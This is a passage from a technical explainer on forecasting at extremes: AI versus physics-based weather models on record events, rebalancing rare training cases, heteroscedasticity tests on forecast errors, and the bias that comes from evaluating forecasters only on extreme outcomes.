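Weather forecasting has produced the largest public tests of how trained models behave at rare extremes. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three neural networks that issue a single forecast (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, to find the most extreme value for each land grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, and counted anything beyond it in 2018 or 2020 as a record. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

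Over all of 2020, every network except Pangu-Weather had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than all of them at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest for short-range forecasts. The networks forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a failure to extrapolate.

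Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, dispute that reading. The networks were trained on squared error, so they estimate the mean of the possible outcomes, which mutes extremes. HRES is a single physical simulation, so it can reach or overshoot an extreme. When records occurred in the study's data, HRES was above the average of the Centre's own physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time. Selecting only record cases therefore favours HRES.

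Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts, which give many possible outcomes instead of one, for temperature over land in 2022. They compared two AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the Centre's 50-member physics-based ensemble and a corrected version of that ensemble. The corrected version replaces the ensemble's output with a normal distribution whose mean and variance come from past errors.

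| Forecast | Heat records above every ensemble member | Records observed per record forecast, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |

The ratios in the last column are the better evidence because they use every forecast, not only those where a record occurred. The raw physics-based ensemble gave records too little probability, and its normal correction gave them too much. A check of the average spread would miss both errors. The AI ensembles gave records close to the right probability.

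This result covers only one variable in one year, and the ranking depended partly on the reference data. When scored against ERA5, the AI systems were ahead on some measures and behind on others. When scored against 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 again beat the physics-based ensemble on the probability of heat records, improving the Brier score (the mean squared error of the stated probabilities) by 10% three days ahead. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational AI ensembles it tested had a larger relative advantage in CRPS over the physics-based ensemble near the cyclones than globally.

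The disagreement therefore concerns two different quantities, a single forecast and a predictive distribution. Zhang and colleagues found that a single squared-error forecast is a poor guide to how hot a record day will be, but the training data may still be enough to support a good predictive distribution. Wessel and colleagues, however, do not rule out a limit to extrapolation.

### Removing peaks and adding them

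The direct test for such a limit is to remove the peaks from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained the AI weather model FourCastNet without any sample in which tropical air pressure fell below 988 hPa, which removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For comparison, they trained another version on a data set of the same size, with other samples removed at random. They trained five copies of each version from different starting values and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones.

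The version trained on randomly thinned data did about as well as the version trained on all the data, so the smaller data set did not cause any failure. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast ordinary weather equally well but could not forecast strong cyclones. As the real pressure fell towards 970 hPa and below, its forecasts barely went under 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, presumably because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

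Ensemble disagreement can reveal estimation uncertainty, but not an error that all the models share. The experiment's forecasts of Hurricane Lee in 2023 are an example. Five copies of the model, each run from 51 slightly different starting conditions, gave 255 forecasts. In the version without strong cyclones, all 255 had the storm weakening at first and staying above 980 hPa for five days, but it intensified rapidly to Category 5.

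A learning curve measures estimation uncertainty more directly. The forecaster trains on increasing amounts of data and plots the error variance on days with high forecasts against 1/n, where n is the number of training peaks. In the regression example with ten coefficients, the variance is about 440 with 100 peaks and 420 with 200. A straight line through these points reaches 400 at 1/n = 0, the variance that would remain with unlimited data. Part of this remainder may still come from not knowing the regime. If so, the errors will fall into two separate groups, and a feature that predicts the regime will make them smaller. The forecaster should keep the natural share of peaks when adding data, because changing it also changes the peak probability that the model learns.

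Adding more peaks to the training data does not help if the records understate them. Global weather data on a grid of about 28 km miss a cyclone's strongest winds, so models trained only on these data forecast cyclones that are too weak. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, added a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, about 10 MB compared with 20 TB of global weather data. They also trained on CRPS instead of squared error, so that the model learned a whole distribution, and used several independently trained networks to represent estimation uncertainty. For 2023 to 2025, their forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as accurate as forecasts made at least a day later by leading operational models. Their system can produce ensembles of up to 1,000 members. An event with a 1% chance is missing from 61% of 50-member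 ensembles, but from almost no 1,000-member ensemble.

### Rebalancing the training data

When forecasters cannot collect more peaks, they often give the existing ones more influence in training. Cost-sensitive methods weight the loss more heavily for rare target values. DenseWeight (2021) bases the weights on a smoothed estimate of how common each value is. Undersampling discards some of the common cases, and oversampling repeats or imitates the rare ones. SMOGN (2017) creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones or adding noise to them. *DADIR* (Shahbazi, Mohammadi and Afsharchi, 2026) traces the later methods. Label distribution smoothing (2021) uses the similarity between neighbouring target values, and Balanced MSE (2022) builds the uneven distribution of targets into the squared-error loss.

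*Histogram Approaches for Imbalanced Data Streams Regression* (Aminian, Ribeiro and Gama, 2025) describes an undersampling method that sorts target values into bins and keeps each case with probability exp(−βρ), where ρ is the number of cases in the case's bin divided by the number in the fullest bin, and β sets the strength of the undersampling. With β = 3, the method keeps 5% of the cases in the fullest bin and 86% of those in a bin one twentieth as full.

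*Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and Rauh, 2025) compared many of these methods on 10 synthetic and 42 real data sets, using neural networks and two kinds of tree model. Most methods reduced errors on rare cases but increased them on common ones, and the methods that helped rare cases most also harmed common cases most. Combining a model trained with rebalancing and one trained without it reduced this trade-off.

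Sung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Strategies for Handling Imbalanced QSAR Regression*, predicted how strongly chemical compounds block hERG, a heart channel that matters for drug safety, on a scale where −100 is the effect of a reference blocker. About 90% of the measurements lie between −19 and 21, but the values of most interest lie between −100 and −20. Weights set to the inverse of the density ranged from 1 to nearly 12,000, so the team capped them. Each cell in the table gives the mean absolute error over all measurements, then the error in the rare range.

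| Training data | Random forest | Boosted trees | Graph neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9.6 / 33.2 | 9.6 / 32.9 | 9.7 / 32.9 |
| Weighted by rarity | 10.4 / 29.0 | 10.6 / 31.7 | 11.9 / 29.2 |
| Undersampled | 12.8 / 24.6 | 11.0 / 34.0 | 14.3 / 26.7 |
| SMOGN | 15.2 / 35.6 | 11.1 / 38.3 | 17.8 / 23.6 |

Every treatment raised the overall error, and no treatment was best for all three models. For the random forest, undersampling cut the error in the rare range by a quarter. It did this by moving predictions towards the rare values, which automatically reduces the error on cases selected for having such values. The model became no better at ranking compounds within that range, where the correlation between predictions and outcomes stayed almost the same, at 0.54 against 0.53.

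Teodoru, Amelio and colleagues (2026), in *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates*, tested whether rebalancing helps when the forecaster can choose which new cases to collect. They studied models that imitate an engineering calculation of whether a slope will collapse. The calculation always gives the same answer for the same slope, so the target has no noise. It produces a factor of safety, and a slope with a factor below 1 is unstable. They started from 300 solved cases and added 300 more, either spread evenly over the inputs or chosen to even out the factors of safety. The rare values were those from 0.5 to 1, which made up 11–12% of the evenly spread cases.

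The balanced choice of cases improved accuracy between 0.5 and 1 but worsened it between 1 and 2, where engineers make design decisions. It had no demonstrated benefit over the whole range from 0.5 to 2, and it was worse in one of four combinations of model and test set. Because the total number of cases was fixed, adding cases in one range meant removing them from another. Balancing is worthwhile only if the rare range matters more to the user.

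### What rebalancing does to the probabilities

Rebalancing also changes the predictive distribution. Let p(y|x) be the true distribution of the outcome given the features x, and let q(y|x) be the model's. If the forecaster weights each case by w(y) and trains on the NLL, the expected loss at x is

−∫ p(y|x) w(y) log q(y|x) dy.

Apart from a constant factor, this is the ordinary NLL for a world in which outcomes follow p(y|x)w(y), rescaled to add up to one. Because the NLL is strictly proper, the model that minimises the loss is

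q(y|x) = p(y|x) w(y) / ∫ p(u|x) w(u) du.

Squared-error training with the same weights gives the mean of this distorted distribution.

In the sales example, giving peak days extra weight makes the reported spread too wide on some days and too narrow on others. Suppose one day in ten is a peak and the forecaster gives peak days nine times the weight, so that they count as much in total as ordinary days. On a day with a true peak probability of 0.1, the learned probability is 0.1 × 9 / (0.1 × 9 + 0.9), or 0.5. This raises the forecast mean from 65 to 125 and the standard deviation from 46 to 76. On a day with a true probability of 0.5, the learned probability is 0.9 and the standard deviation falls from 76 to 49. The stated 90% interval, from 50 to 232, contains only 72% of outcomes on such a day.

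Keeping only one ordinary day in nine has the same effect on the probabilities and also discards data, which adds uncertainty to the estimates for ordinary days. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) measured how much resampling harms predicted probabilities in classification, using five data sets and two kinds of tree ensemble. The interpolation method SMOTE worsened calibration only slightly, while random undersampling worsened it a lot, and increasingly so as the imbalance grew. At 70 common cases to each rare one, the harm from undersampling came mainly from having too little data left.

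If the weights are known, the forecaster can correct the learned distribution by dividing it by w(y) and rescaling it to add up to one. With two regimes, this means dividing the learned odds of a peak by the weight. For example, if the weight is 9, a learned probability of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 1/9, so the corrected probability is 0.1. If the model produces samples instead of a formula, the forecaster weights each sample by 1/w(y). The correction needs a full predictive distribution, because the true mean generally cannot be recovered from a weighted mean alone. It is also inexact for artificial cases such as those from SMOGN, which change the features of the rare cases as well as their number.

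A forecaster who wants to guard against costly shortfalls can also use a higher quantile without changing the training data. If the true probability of a peak is 0.1, a shop that stocks 200 units runs short on 5% of days. If the shop aims for the same 5% but uses the uncorrected probability of 0.5, it stocks 226 units and runs short on only 1% of days.

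## How can the pattern be found in past forecast errors?

Counting noise, shared shocks, curved responses and rare peaks can all make spread grow with the level. A forecaster's past errors can show whether this happens in their forecasts, and how steeply. The analyst should plot the errors first, then estimate the scaling exponent γ with an interval, and run formal tests last, because a plot can reveal a bias or an outlier that would make the tests misleading.

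### Which errors to use

The errors should come from held-out forecasts, meaning forecasts of outcomes the model did not see in training. Errors on the training data tend to be too small, especially where examples are few, because the model fits those data too closely. In a linear regression with k coefficients and n examples, the average squared residual on the training data is about σ²(1 − k/n), where σ² is the true noise variance. If a forecaster fits ten coefficients to 20 peak days with a noise standard deviation of 20, the training residuals have a standard deviation of only about 14. A large neural network can reproduce its training data almost exactly, which leaves residuals near zero at every level of the target.

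For a time series, the analyst fits the model on data up to some date, forecasts the following periods, moves the date forward and repeats. Each record holds the forecast, its horizon and the outcome. The analyst should examine one horizon at a time and sort the cases by forecast, because sorting them by outcome creates false patterns.

### Two plots

The first plot puts the forecast on the horizontal axis and the residual on the vertical axis. If the spread is constant and the forecasts are unbiased, the points form a level band around zero. If the spread grows with the level, the band widens from left to right. A band that bends away from zero indicates bias, and two separate bands at high forecasts suggest that the forecaster could not tell which regime was coming.

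People tend to judge the width of a band of plotted errors by its most extreme points, and a larger group has more of them. For normal errors with the same standard deviation, the gap between the largest and smallest averages about 6.5 standard deviations in a group of 1,000 and 5.0 in a group of 100. So with 1,000 ordinary forecasts and 100 high ones, a constant spread looks as if it narrows for the high forecasts, and a spread that grows slightly can look constant.

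Plotting the absolute errors with a smooth curve through them avoids this problem. *Detecting heteroskedasticity in nonparametric regression using weighted empirical processes* (2016) describes the plot of absolute residuals against fitted values as a key tool. A common refinement is to divide each residual by the standard deviation of all residuals and plot the square root of the absolute value. Absolute errors are heavily skewed, with many small values and a few large ones. The square root makes them nearly symmetric, so the large ones have less influence on the curve.

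For normal errors with constant spread, the curve is flat at about 0.82. In the earlier example of hourly forecasts, the standard deviation was 5 in ordinary hours, 20 in peak hours and 7.9 overall. The curve would rise from about 0.65 at ordinary forecasts to 1.31 at peak forecasts. Because of the square root, the curve only doubles when the spread quadruples.

### Estimating the exponent

Suppose each residual e equals c × level^γ × z, where z is random noise with the same distribution at every level. Taking logarithms of the absolute values gives

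ln|e| = ln c + γ × ln(level) + ln|z|.

A regression of ln|e| on the logarithm of the forecast therefore has slope γ. In 1966, R. E. Park proposed a version with squared residuals, which has slope 2γ. Recovering c from the intercept of the ln|e| regression requires adding 0.64 before taking the exponential, because ln|z| averages −0.64 when z is standard normal.

The standard deviation of ln|z| is 1.11 for normal errors, so the standard error of the slope is about

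1.11 / (s × √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the forecasts. Suppose there are 200 forecasts and s is 0.5, so that a forecast one standard deviation above the average is 2.7 times as large as one the same distance below it. The standard error is then 0.16. An estimate of 0.75 has a 95% interval from 0.44 to 1.06, which includes both Poisson-like and proportional spread. An interval of ±0.1 would take about 1,900 forecasts. A single product with four years of weekly sales can therefore show that its spread grows, but usually cannot show which exponent is right.

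If the errors are normal, fitting c and γ by minimising the normal NLL of the residuals reduces the standard error from 0.16 to 0.10 with the same 200 forecasts. The log regression is safer when the tails are heavy, because the NLL contains squared residuals and a few extreme errors can dominate the fit. For errors from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces frequent extreme values, the log regression's interval is only 9% wider than for normal errors.

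The log regression cannot include forecasts that are exactly right, as count forecasts sometimes are, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Dropping those cases removes small errors mainly at low levels, which biases γ downwards. Fitting |e| = c′ × level^γ directly by nonlinear least squares avoids this. Electricity price forecasts can be negative, and then no power law of the level applies. The log–log relation can also be curved, as it is for overdispersed counts, whose exponent rises from 1/2 towards 1. Drawing a smooth curve through the log–log plot before reporting a single γ can reveal this.

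### The formal tests

The tests below apply to residuals from which the analyst has already removed any bias. Each test has the null hypothesis that the spread is constant and produces a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the squared residuals that the regression accounts for, and n is the number of cases.

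| Test | Null hypothesis | Steps | Statistic and its distribution under the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breusch–Pagan (1979) | Variance does not change with the forecast; errors are normal | Divide the squared residuals by their mean and regress them on the forecast | Half the explained sum of squares; chi-squared, 1 degree of freedom |
| Koenker's version (1981) | The same, without normality | Regress the squared residuals on the forecast | LM = nR²; chi-squared, 1 degree of freedom |
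| White (1980), applied to the forecast | Variance does not change with the forecast or its square | Regress the squared residuals on the forecast and its square | LM = nR²; chi-squared, 2 degrees of freedom |
| Goldfeld–Quandt (1965) | Variance is the same for low and high forecasts; errors are normal | Sort by forecast, drop the middle third, compute the residual variance in each outer third | High variance divided by low variance; F distribution |
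| Engle's ARCH test (1982) | Variance does not change with the last q squared errors | Regress each squared residual on the q before it | LM = nR²; chi-squared, q degrees of freedom |

With 200 forecasts and an R² of 0.05, Koenker's statistic is 10 and the p-value is about 0.002. White's test with the same R² also gives 10, but its p-value is 0.007 because the regression has an extra term. In the Goldfeld–Quandt test, each outer third contains about 67 of the 200 forecasts and the 5% threshold for the variance ratio is about 1.5, so a spread 23% larger among high forecasts is enough to reject equal variance.

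The original Breusch–Pagan statistic is reliable only for normal errors. It equals Koenker's statistic multiplied by (κ − 1)/2, where κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised errors. Normal errors have a kurtosis of 3, which makes the two statistics equal. At a kurtosis of 9, the original statistic is four times Koenker's, and a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 33% of the time.

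The Breusch–Pagan and Goldfeld–Quandt tests suit a spread that moves in one direction. El-Kotory and Ebrahim (2026), in *Three-group variance-ratio tests for heteroscedasticity in linear regression*, simulated variances that were high at both ends or high in the middle. Both tests had an average power (the share of real changes in variance detected) below 15%. White's test did better when the variance followed one of the model's features, with 53% when variance was high at both ends and 36% when it was high in the middle. This matters for electricity prices, whose spread can be wide at both low and high price levels.

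White's original test uses all the model's features, their squares and their products. With four features this makes 14 terms, and the test's average power in the same simulations fell to 18%. The version with just the forecast and its square always has two terms, and it tests only whether the spread changes with the forecast. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the Breusch–Pagan test to machine learning models of critical heat flux, a limit on how well boiling water can cool a surface, by regressing squared residuals on the input features. A rejection means that the spread changes with some feature, but not necessarily one that raises the forecast.

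Engle's test detects clustering in time and does not use the forecast, so it can reject even when only the level matters. In the hourly example, suppose each peak hour has a 70% chance of being followed by another. Large errors then come in runs because peaks do. In 1,000 hours, Engle's statistic with one lag would be about 34, against a 5% threshold of 3.84, even though past errors add no information once the forecast is known. To separate the two explanations, the analyst can regress the squared residual on both the forecast and the previous squared residual. In this example, the coefficient on the previous squared residual would be close to zero.

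The same tests can check a model's own estimate of its spread. The analyst divides each residual by its predicted standard deviation and tests whether the squared results still vary with the predicted mean or spread. *Multi-Modal Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Network with Mixture of Experts* (2026) did this for two ensembles of neural networks that predict soil organic carbon. For one ensemble, the squares varied with the predicted spread (p = 0.002) but not with the predicted mean (p = 0.52). For the other, they varied with the predicted mean (p = 0.002) but not with the predicted spread (p = 0.61). Either check alone would have missed the problem in one of the ensembles.

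### What misleads the tests

Bias in the forecasts can look like a changing spread, because a squared residual contains the squared bias as well as the noise. Suppose the errors always have a standard deviation of 10, and the forecasts are right on average in the lower half of the range but 10 units too low in the upper half. The mean squared residual is then 100 in the lower half and 200 in the upper half. With 200 forecasts, comparing the two halves by Koenker's method gives a statistic of about 12 and a p-value below 0.001, although the spread is constant. *Calibration of inexact computer models with heteroscedastic errors* (2019) warns that most tests assume a correct model of the mean and may falsely indicate a changing variance if that model is wrong. Forecasts often underpredict rare peaks, so the analyst should fit a smooth curve to the residuals as a function of the forecast, subtract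 it, and test what is left.

Pooling different groups causes a similar error. *Robust Tests for Heteroskedasticity in Nonparametric Regression under Covariate-Dependent Higher-Order Moments* (Feng and Song, 2026) tests whether the variance of earnings changes with height in a British cohort. Constant variance was rejected for the weekly earnings of men and women together, but not for either sex alone. The mix of men and women changes with height, so the pooled variance partly reflects the gap between their average earnings. The separate samples are also smaller and give the test less power, so the failure to reject does not prove that the variance is constant within each sex. A retailer who pools products with different forecast biases faces the same problem.

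**Correlated errors.** The nR² formula assumes that each case adds independent information. If a planner forecasts total sales over the next four weeks, and does so every week, consecutive errors share three weeks of demand. When the weekly errors are independent and normal and the forecast changes slowly, this overlap makes nR² about 2.75 times too large. Correcting for it reduces a statistic of 10 to about 3.6 and raises the p-value from 0.002 to 0.06. The analyst can keep only every fourth error, or use standard errors that allow for the overlap.

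Errors can also persist from one period to the next even when the periods do not overlap. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, followed 2,901 US firms over 31 quarters. Each firm's errors were similar from quarter to quarter, so the 89,931 firm-quarters were equivalent to only about 3,600 to 58,500 independent observations, depending on the regression.

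A few outliers among the errors of high forecasts can make a constant spread seem to change, and a few among the errors of low forecasts can hide a real change. El-Kotory and Ebrahim measured both effects in simulated regressions with one feature. Each sample in the table has 60 observations. Outliers make up 10% of the errors and come from a distribution seven times as wide as that of the rest. The tests have a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Where the spread really changes, it varies by a factor of about 3.3 over the range of the feature.

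| Test | False alarms, normal errors | False alarms, with outliers | Detections, normal errors | Detections, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenker's version of Breusch–Pagan | 6.1% | 4.0% | 90.3% | 6.4% |
| White | 6.1% | 4.8% | 77.3% | 7.5% |
| Goldfeld–Quandt | 5.6% | 56.3% | 89.9% | 55.0% |
| White, after removing outliers | 4.5% | 4.3% | 49.4% | 46.2% |
| Three-group robust test | 4.1% | 8.0% | 57.4% | 55.4% |

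With outliers, the Goldfeld–Quandt test rejects constant spread about as often when the spread is constant as when it changes, so its result is uninformative. Koenker's and White's tests keep their false-alarm rate but detect almost nothing, even in larger samples. With 150 observations and outliers, Koenker's test detected only 6.1% of real changes in spread, while White's test after an outlier screen detected 94.6%. El-Kotory and Ebrahim's robust test sorts the cases and splits them into three equal groups. It estimates each group's error scale from roughly the smallest three quarters of the squared residuals, then compares the largest scale with the smallest. The test also detects U-shaped patterns, but it gives too many false alarms when the outliers cluster in one group.

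Trimming can remove useful data, because the largest misses at high forecasts may be either recording errors or the demand surges that the analyst wants to plan for. An analyst who screens outliers should look at each one and estimate γ both with and without them.

Testing each of 1,000 products at the 5% level gives about 50 false alarms if every product's spread is constant. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/1,000, the next with 0.05/999 and so on, and stops flagging products at the first p-value above its threshold. The method is strict, so it will miss some products whose spread does grow with the level.

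In a large sample, the test can reject constant variance even when the effect is small, because the statistic is n × R². An R² of 0.0005 with 20,000 forecasts gives the same p-value as an R² of 0.05 with 200. Jonnalagedda and colleagues tested whether the error variance depends on firm size and rejected constant variance in all 2,604 regressions, even after allowing for the dependence among each firm's quarters. But the median R² was only 0.018, and they describe the effect as real but small.

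R² is a poor measure of the effect because a single squared error is a noisy estimate of the variance behind it. In the hourly example, a fourfold difference in spread gives an R² of only 0.28. Suppose instead that half the cases have a higher spread than the other half. If the errors are normal, an R² of 0.018 means that the spread in the first half is about 22% higher. If the errors in each half have a kurtosis of 21, the same R² means that it is almost three times as high. The firm data have very heavy tails, so the low R² does not establish that the effect is small. The estimate of γ, or the ratio of the spread at high forecasts to the spread at low ones, is a better summary.

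The tests also check only the variance. For men's hourly earnings, Feng and Song rejected the hypothesis that the whole error distribution stays the same, but not the hypothesis of constant variance. Errors can become more lopsided at high levels without becoming more spread out, which a planner who stocks to the 95% quantile would need to know.

### A test on 153 products

*Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors* (Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña, 2026) applies these tests to the choice of safety stock, the inventory a company holds against forecast errors. The study used weekly forecasts from a consumer goods company, with error distributions estimated on 2021 to 2024 and inventory simulated for 2025. The company set its safety stock as a fixed number of days of forecast sales, which amounts to assuming that γ is 1 for every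 product.

The 153 products made up 96% of production volume. The study left out 65 others: 21 with too little history, 23 whose forecasts were far too optimistic, and 21 for which the method would have required more than a month of sales in stock. The results therefore apply to products with moderate forecast errors.

For each product, the researchers added up the forecast errors over a four-week period beginning four weeks after the planning date, because production plans are fixed for the first four weeks. In the Breusch–Pagan test, the error variance depended on forecast volume for 47.1% of products, with statistics from about 4 to 55. A related test by Koenker and Bassett, with Holm's correction, gave 43.1%. Both shares may be too high because the four-week errors overlap from one week to the next, and the weekly errors were themselves correlated for more than half of the products. The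 lowest statistics, about 4, would barely pass the 5% threshold even without overlap.

The researchers then fitted a rule to each product's squared errors:

variance = ω + β × forecast,

where neither ω nor β can be negative. The spread is the square root of this, so the rule allows an exponent between 0 and 1/2. With ω = 400 and β = 5, for example, a forecast of 100 units has a standard deviation of 30 and a forecast of 400 units has one of 49. The company's proportional rule would raise it from 30 to 120. Because the rule is fitted to squared errors, it also absorbs any bias that changes with the forecast, as the researchers acknowledge.

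The rule widens or narrows an error distribution fitted separately to each product, and safety stock is then set to a target of delivering 98% of the units customers order. Compared with the company's method, the whole procedure cut average weekly inventory by 9.9%, from 287,704 to 259,334 units, and peak inventory by 19.1%. The share of units delivered rose from 96.7% to 97.4% in total, but its average across products fell by 0.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The share of weeks without a stockout fell from 96.1% to 95.3%.

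Fernández-Palacios and colleagues tested the variance rule by switching it off and keeping the rest of the method. On average, the rule reduced inventory by 12 units per product (p = 0.50) and raised the share of units delivered by 0.14 points (p = 0.45), so neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The whole method reduced inventory by 185 units per product, so nearly all of the reduction came from its other parts, including dropping the company's proportional scaling.

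The rule helped more where the evidence of dependence was stronger. The gain in units delivered was 0.93 points larger for a product at the 75th percentile of the Breusch–Pagan statistic than for one at the 25th (p = 0.04). The statistic reasonably indicates the strength of the effect here because the products had histories of similar length. However, this was one of several analyses of the same data, and there was no significant difference in a simple comparison of products with and without detected dependence (p = 0.17).

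The weak average effect may partly come from the form of the rule. A product whose spread is proportional to its forecast would need an exponent of 1, which the rule cannot produce, and the researchers leave power-law alternatives to future work. In addition, unplanned promotions on two fast-selling products caused about 35% of all the units short in 2025. No rule based on the forecast could have covered these shortages, because the forecasts gave no sign of the promotions.

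## How should errors at low and high levels be compared fairly?

If spread grows with the level, even a perfect forecaster makes larger errors, on average, at high levels. Larger errors there are therefore weak evidence that the forecaster is handling those levels badly. A fair comparison has to allow for the noise that no forecaster could avoid. It can also go wrong earlier, when the analyst decides which cases count as high.

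### Sorting by the outcome

Suppose the forecast μ varies from day to day with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The outcome is μ plus noise whose standard deviation is 10 every day. The forecasts are perfect and the errors are homoscedastic.

An analyst now picks out the days when the outcome was close to 140. An outcome that high usually needs both a high forecast and a large positive error. Forecasts and noise have equal variances here, so on average each supplies half of the excess over 100. The average forecast on those days was 120, and the average error was 20. More generally, if forecasts are normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, then

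average forecast when the outcome is y = m + k(y − m), with k = s²/(s² + σ²).

The forecasts behind a given outcome have a variance of s²σ²/(s² + σ²) around this average, which is 50 in the example. The root mean squared error (RMSE) combines the average error and this scatter.

| Cases selected | Average error | Standard deviation of errors | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome near 60 | −20 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
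| Outcome near 100 | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Outcome near 120 | 10 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| Outcome near 140 | 20 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Forecast near any value | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The RMSE triples between outcomes of 100 and 140 although the noise never changes. All of the increase comes from the average error, because the scatter within each group stays at 7.1. Many real quantities have a long upper tail but no long lower tail, so an analyst would see only the rising half of this pattern and could easily mistake it for heteroscedasticity.

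The effect is strongest for quantities that are hard to forecast and shrinks when the forecasts account for most of the variation. If the forecasts' standard deviation is 30 instead of 10, k is 0.9, and the RMSE is 9.5 at an outcome of 100 and 10.3 at 140.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, derives the same effect for supermarket sales. Bayes' rule weights each possible selling rate by how common it is and how likely it is to produce the observed sales. Suppose the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 a day, sales are Poisson, and the forecaster knows every rate exactly. Products that sold s units then have an average forecast of (s + 1) × 2/3. The average is 14 for products that sold 20, which looks like a serious underforecast, and 0.67 for products that sold nothing. Tichy points out that every unsold product must look overforecast,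 because no forecast can be below zero.

How high the forecast should have been also depends on the context. Ten sales in a day would probably be a record for a small luxury car dealer but low for a supermarket's orange juice. Grouping by forecast removes this dependence. Products with a forecast of 14 should average 14 sales, regardless of the other products in the assortment. Tichy adds that checking only the overall average is too weak, since a forecaster could randomly shuffle the forecasts among the products and still pass.

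### The forecaster's dilemma

The same selection happens whenever people judge forecasts only after something extreme has occurred. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that this can rank a deliberately bad forecaster above a perfect one. They simulated 10,000 outcomes from a standard normal distribution in which one third of the variance was predictable and the rest was noise. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, an uninformed forecaster always issued the overall distribution, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to every perfect forecast. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) and the CRPS for all cases and for the largest 5% of outcomes.

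| Forecaster | MAE, all | MAE, top 5% | CRPS, all | CRPS, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Uninformed | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. The extremist therefore scores better on the extreme cases despite being far worse overall. With this bias and cut-off, the extremist has the lower squared error on these cases once noise makes up more than about 61% of the target's variance.

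Selecting cases by their outcome ranks forecasters the same way as multiplying each score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. As with rebalanced training data, the best forecast under this weighted score is proportional to w(y) times the true density. If the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, a forecaster scores best by predicting every day that the outcome will certainly exceed the threshold.

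Percentage errors have a milder form of the same fault. Dividing each absolute error by the outcome gives low outcomes more weight, which favours low forecasts. For a lognormal quantity whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, the forecast with the smallest expected percentage error is 22% below the true median. Dividing by the forecast instead favours high forecasts, because raising the forecast increases the divisor.

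Lerch and colleagues also compared four models of quarterly US GDP growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. One was a simple autoregression, which predicts each value from recent ones, with a constant error variance. Another let both its coefficients and its variance change over time. Over all quarters, the flexible model had a lower CRPS than the simple one for both variables, for example 0.143 versus 0.167 for inflation in the current quarter.

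They then kept only the roughly 10% of quarters with very low growth or very high inflation. The constant-variance autoregression now scored better than the flexible one for both variables, at horizons of one and four quarters. An analyst who looked only at these quarters would have chosen constant spread over changing spread based on about a dozen observations. All four models also appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is implausible.

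Lerch and colleagues cite a similar finding by Denrell and Fang (2010) that, in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters, those who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

A user who cares mostly about high values still needs a way to emphasise them. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by giving some thresholds x in the CRPS integral more weight than others:

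twCRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

With w(x) = 1 for x above some value r and 0 below it, the score measures only how well the forecaster predicted the chance of exceeding each level above r. The weight does not depend on the outcome, so the score remains proper. Quiet days still count, because a false alarm on one worsens the score.

The earlier sales example, with a mean of 50 on ordinary days and 200 on peak days, shows the difference. Suppose one day in ten is a peak. An honest forecaster who cannot tell the days apart gives every day a 10% chance of being a peak, while an alarmist forecasts a peak with certainty every day. The table gives their average scores for thresholds above 150.

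| Forecaster | Ordinary days | Peak days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.4 | 43 | 4.6 |
| Alarmist | 39 | 11 | 36 |

The alarmist scores almost four times better on peak days but almost eight times worse over all days. A threshold-weighted score therefore protects against exaggeration only if the analyst averages it over every case.

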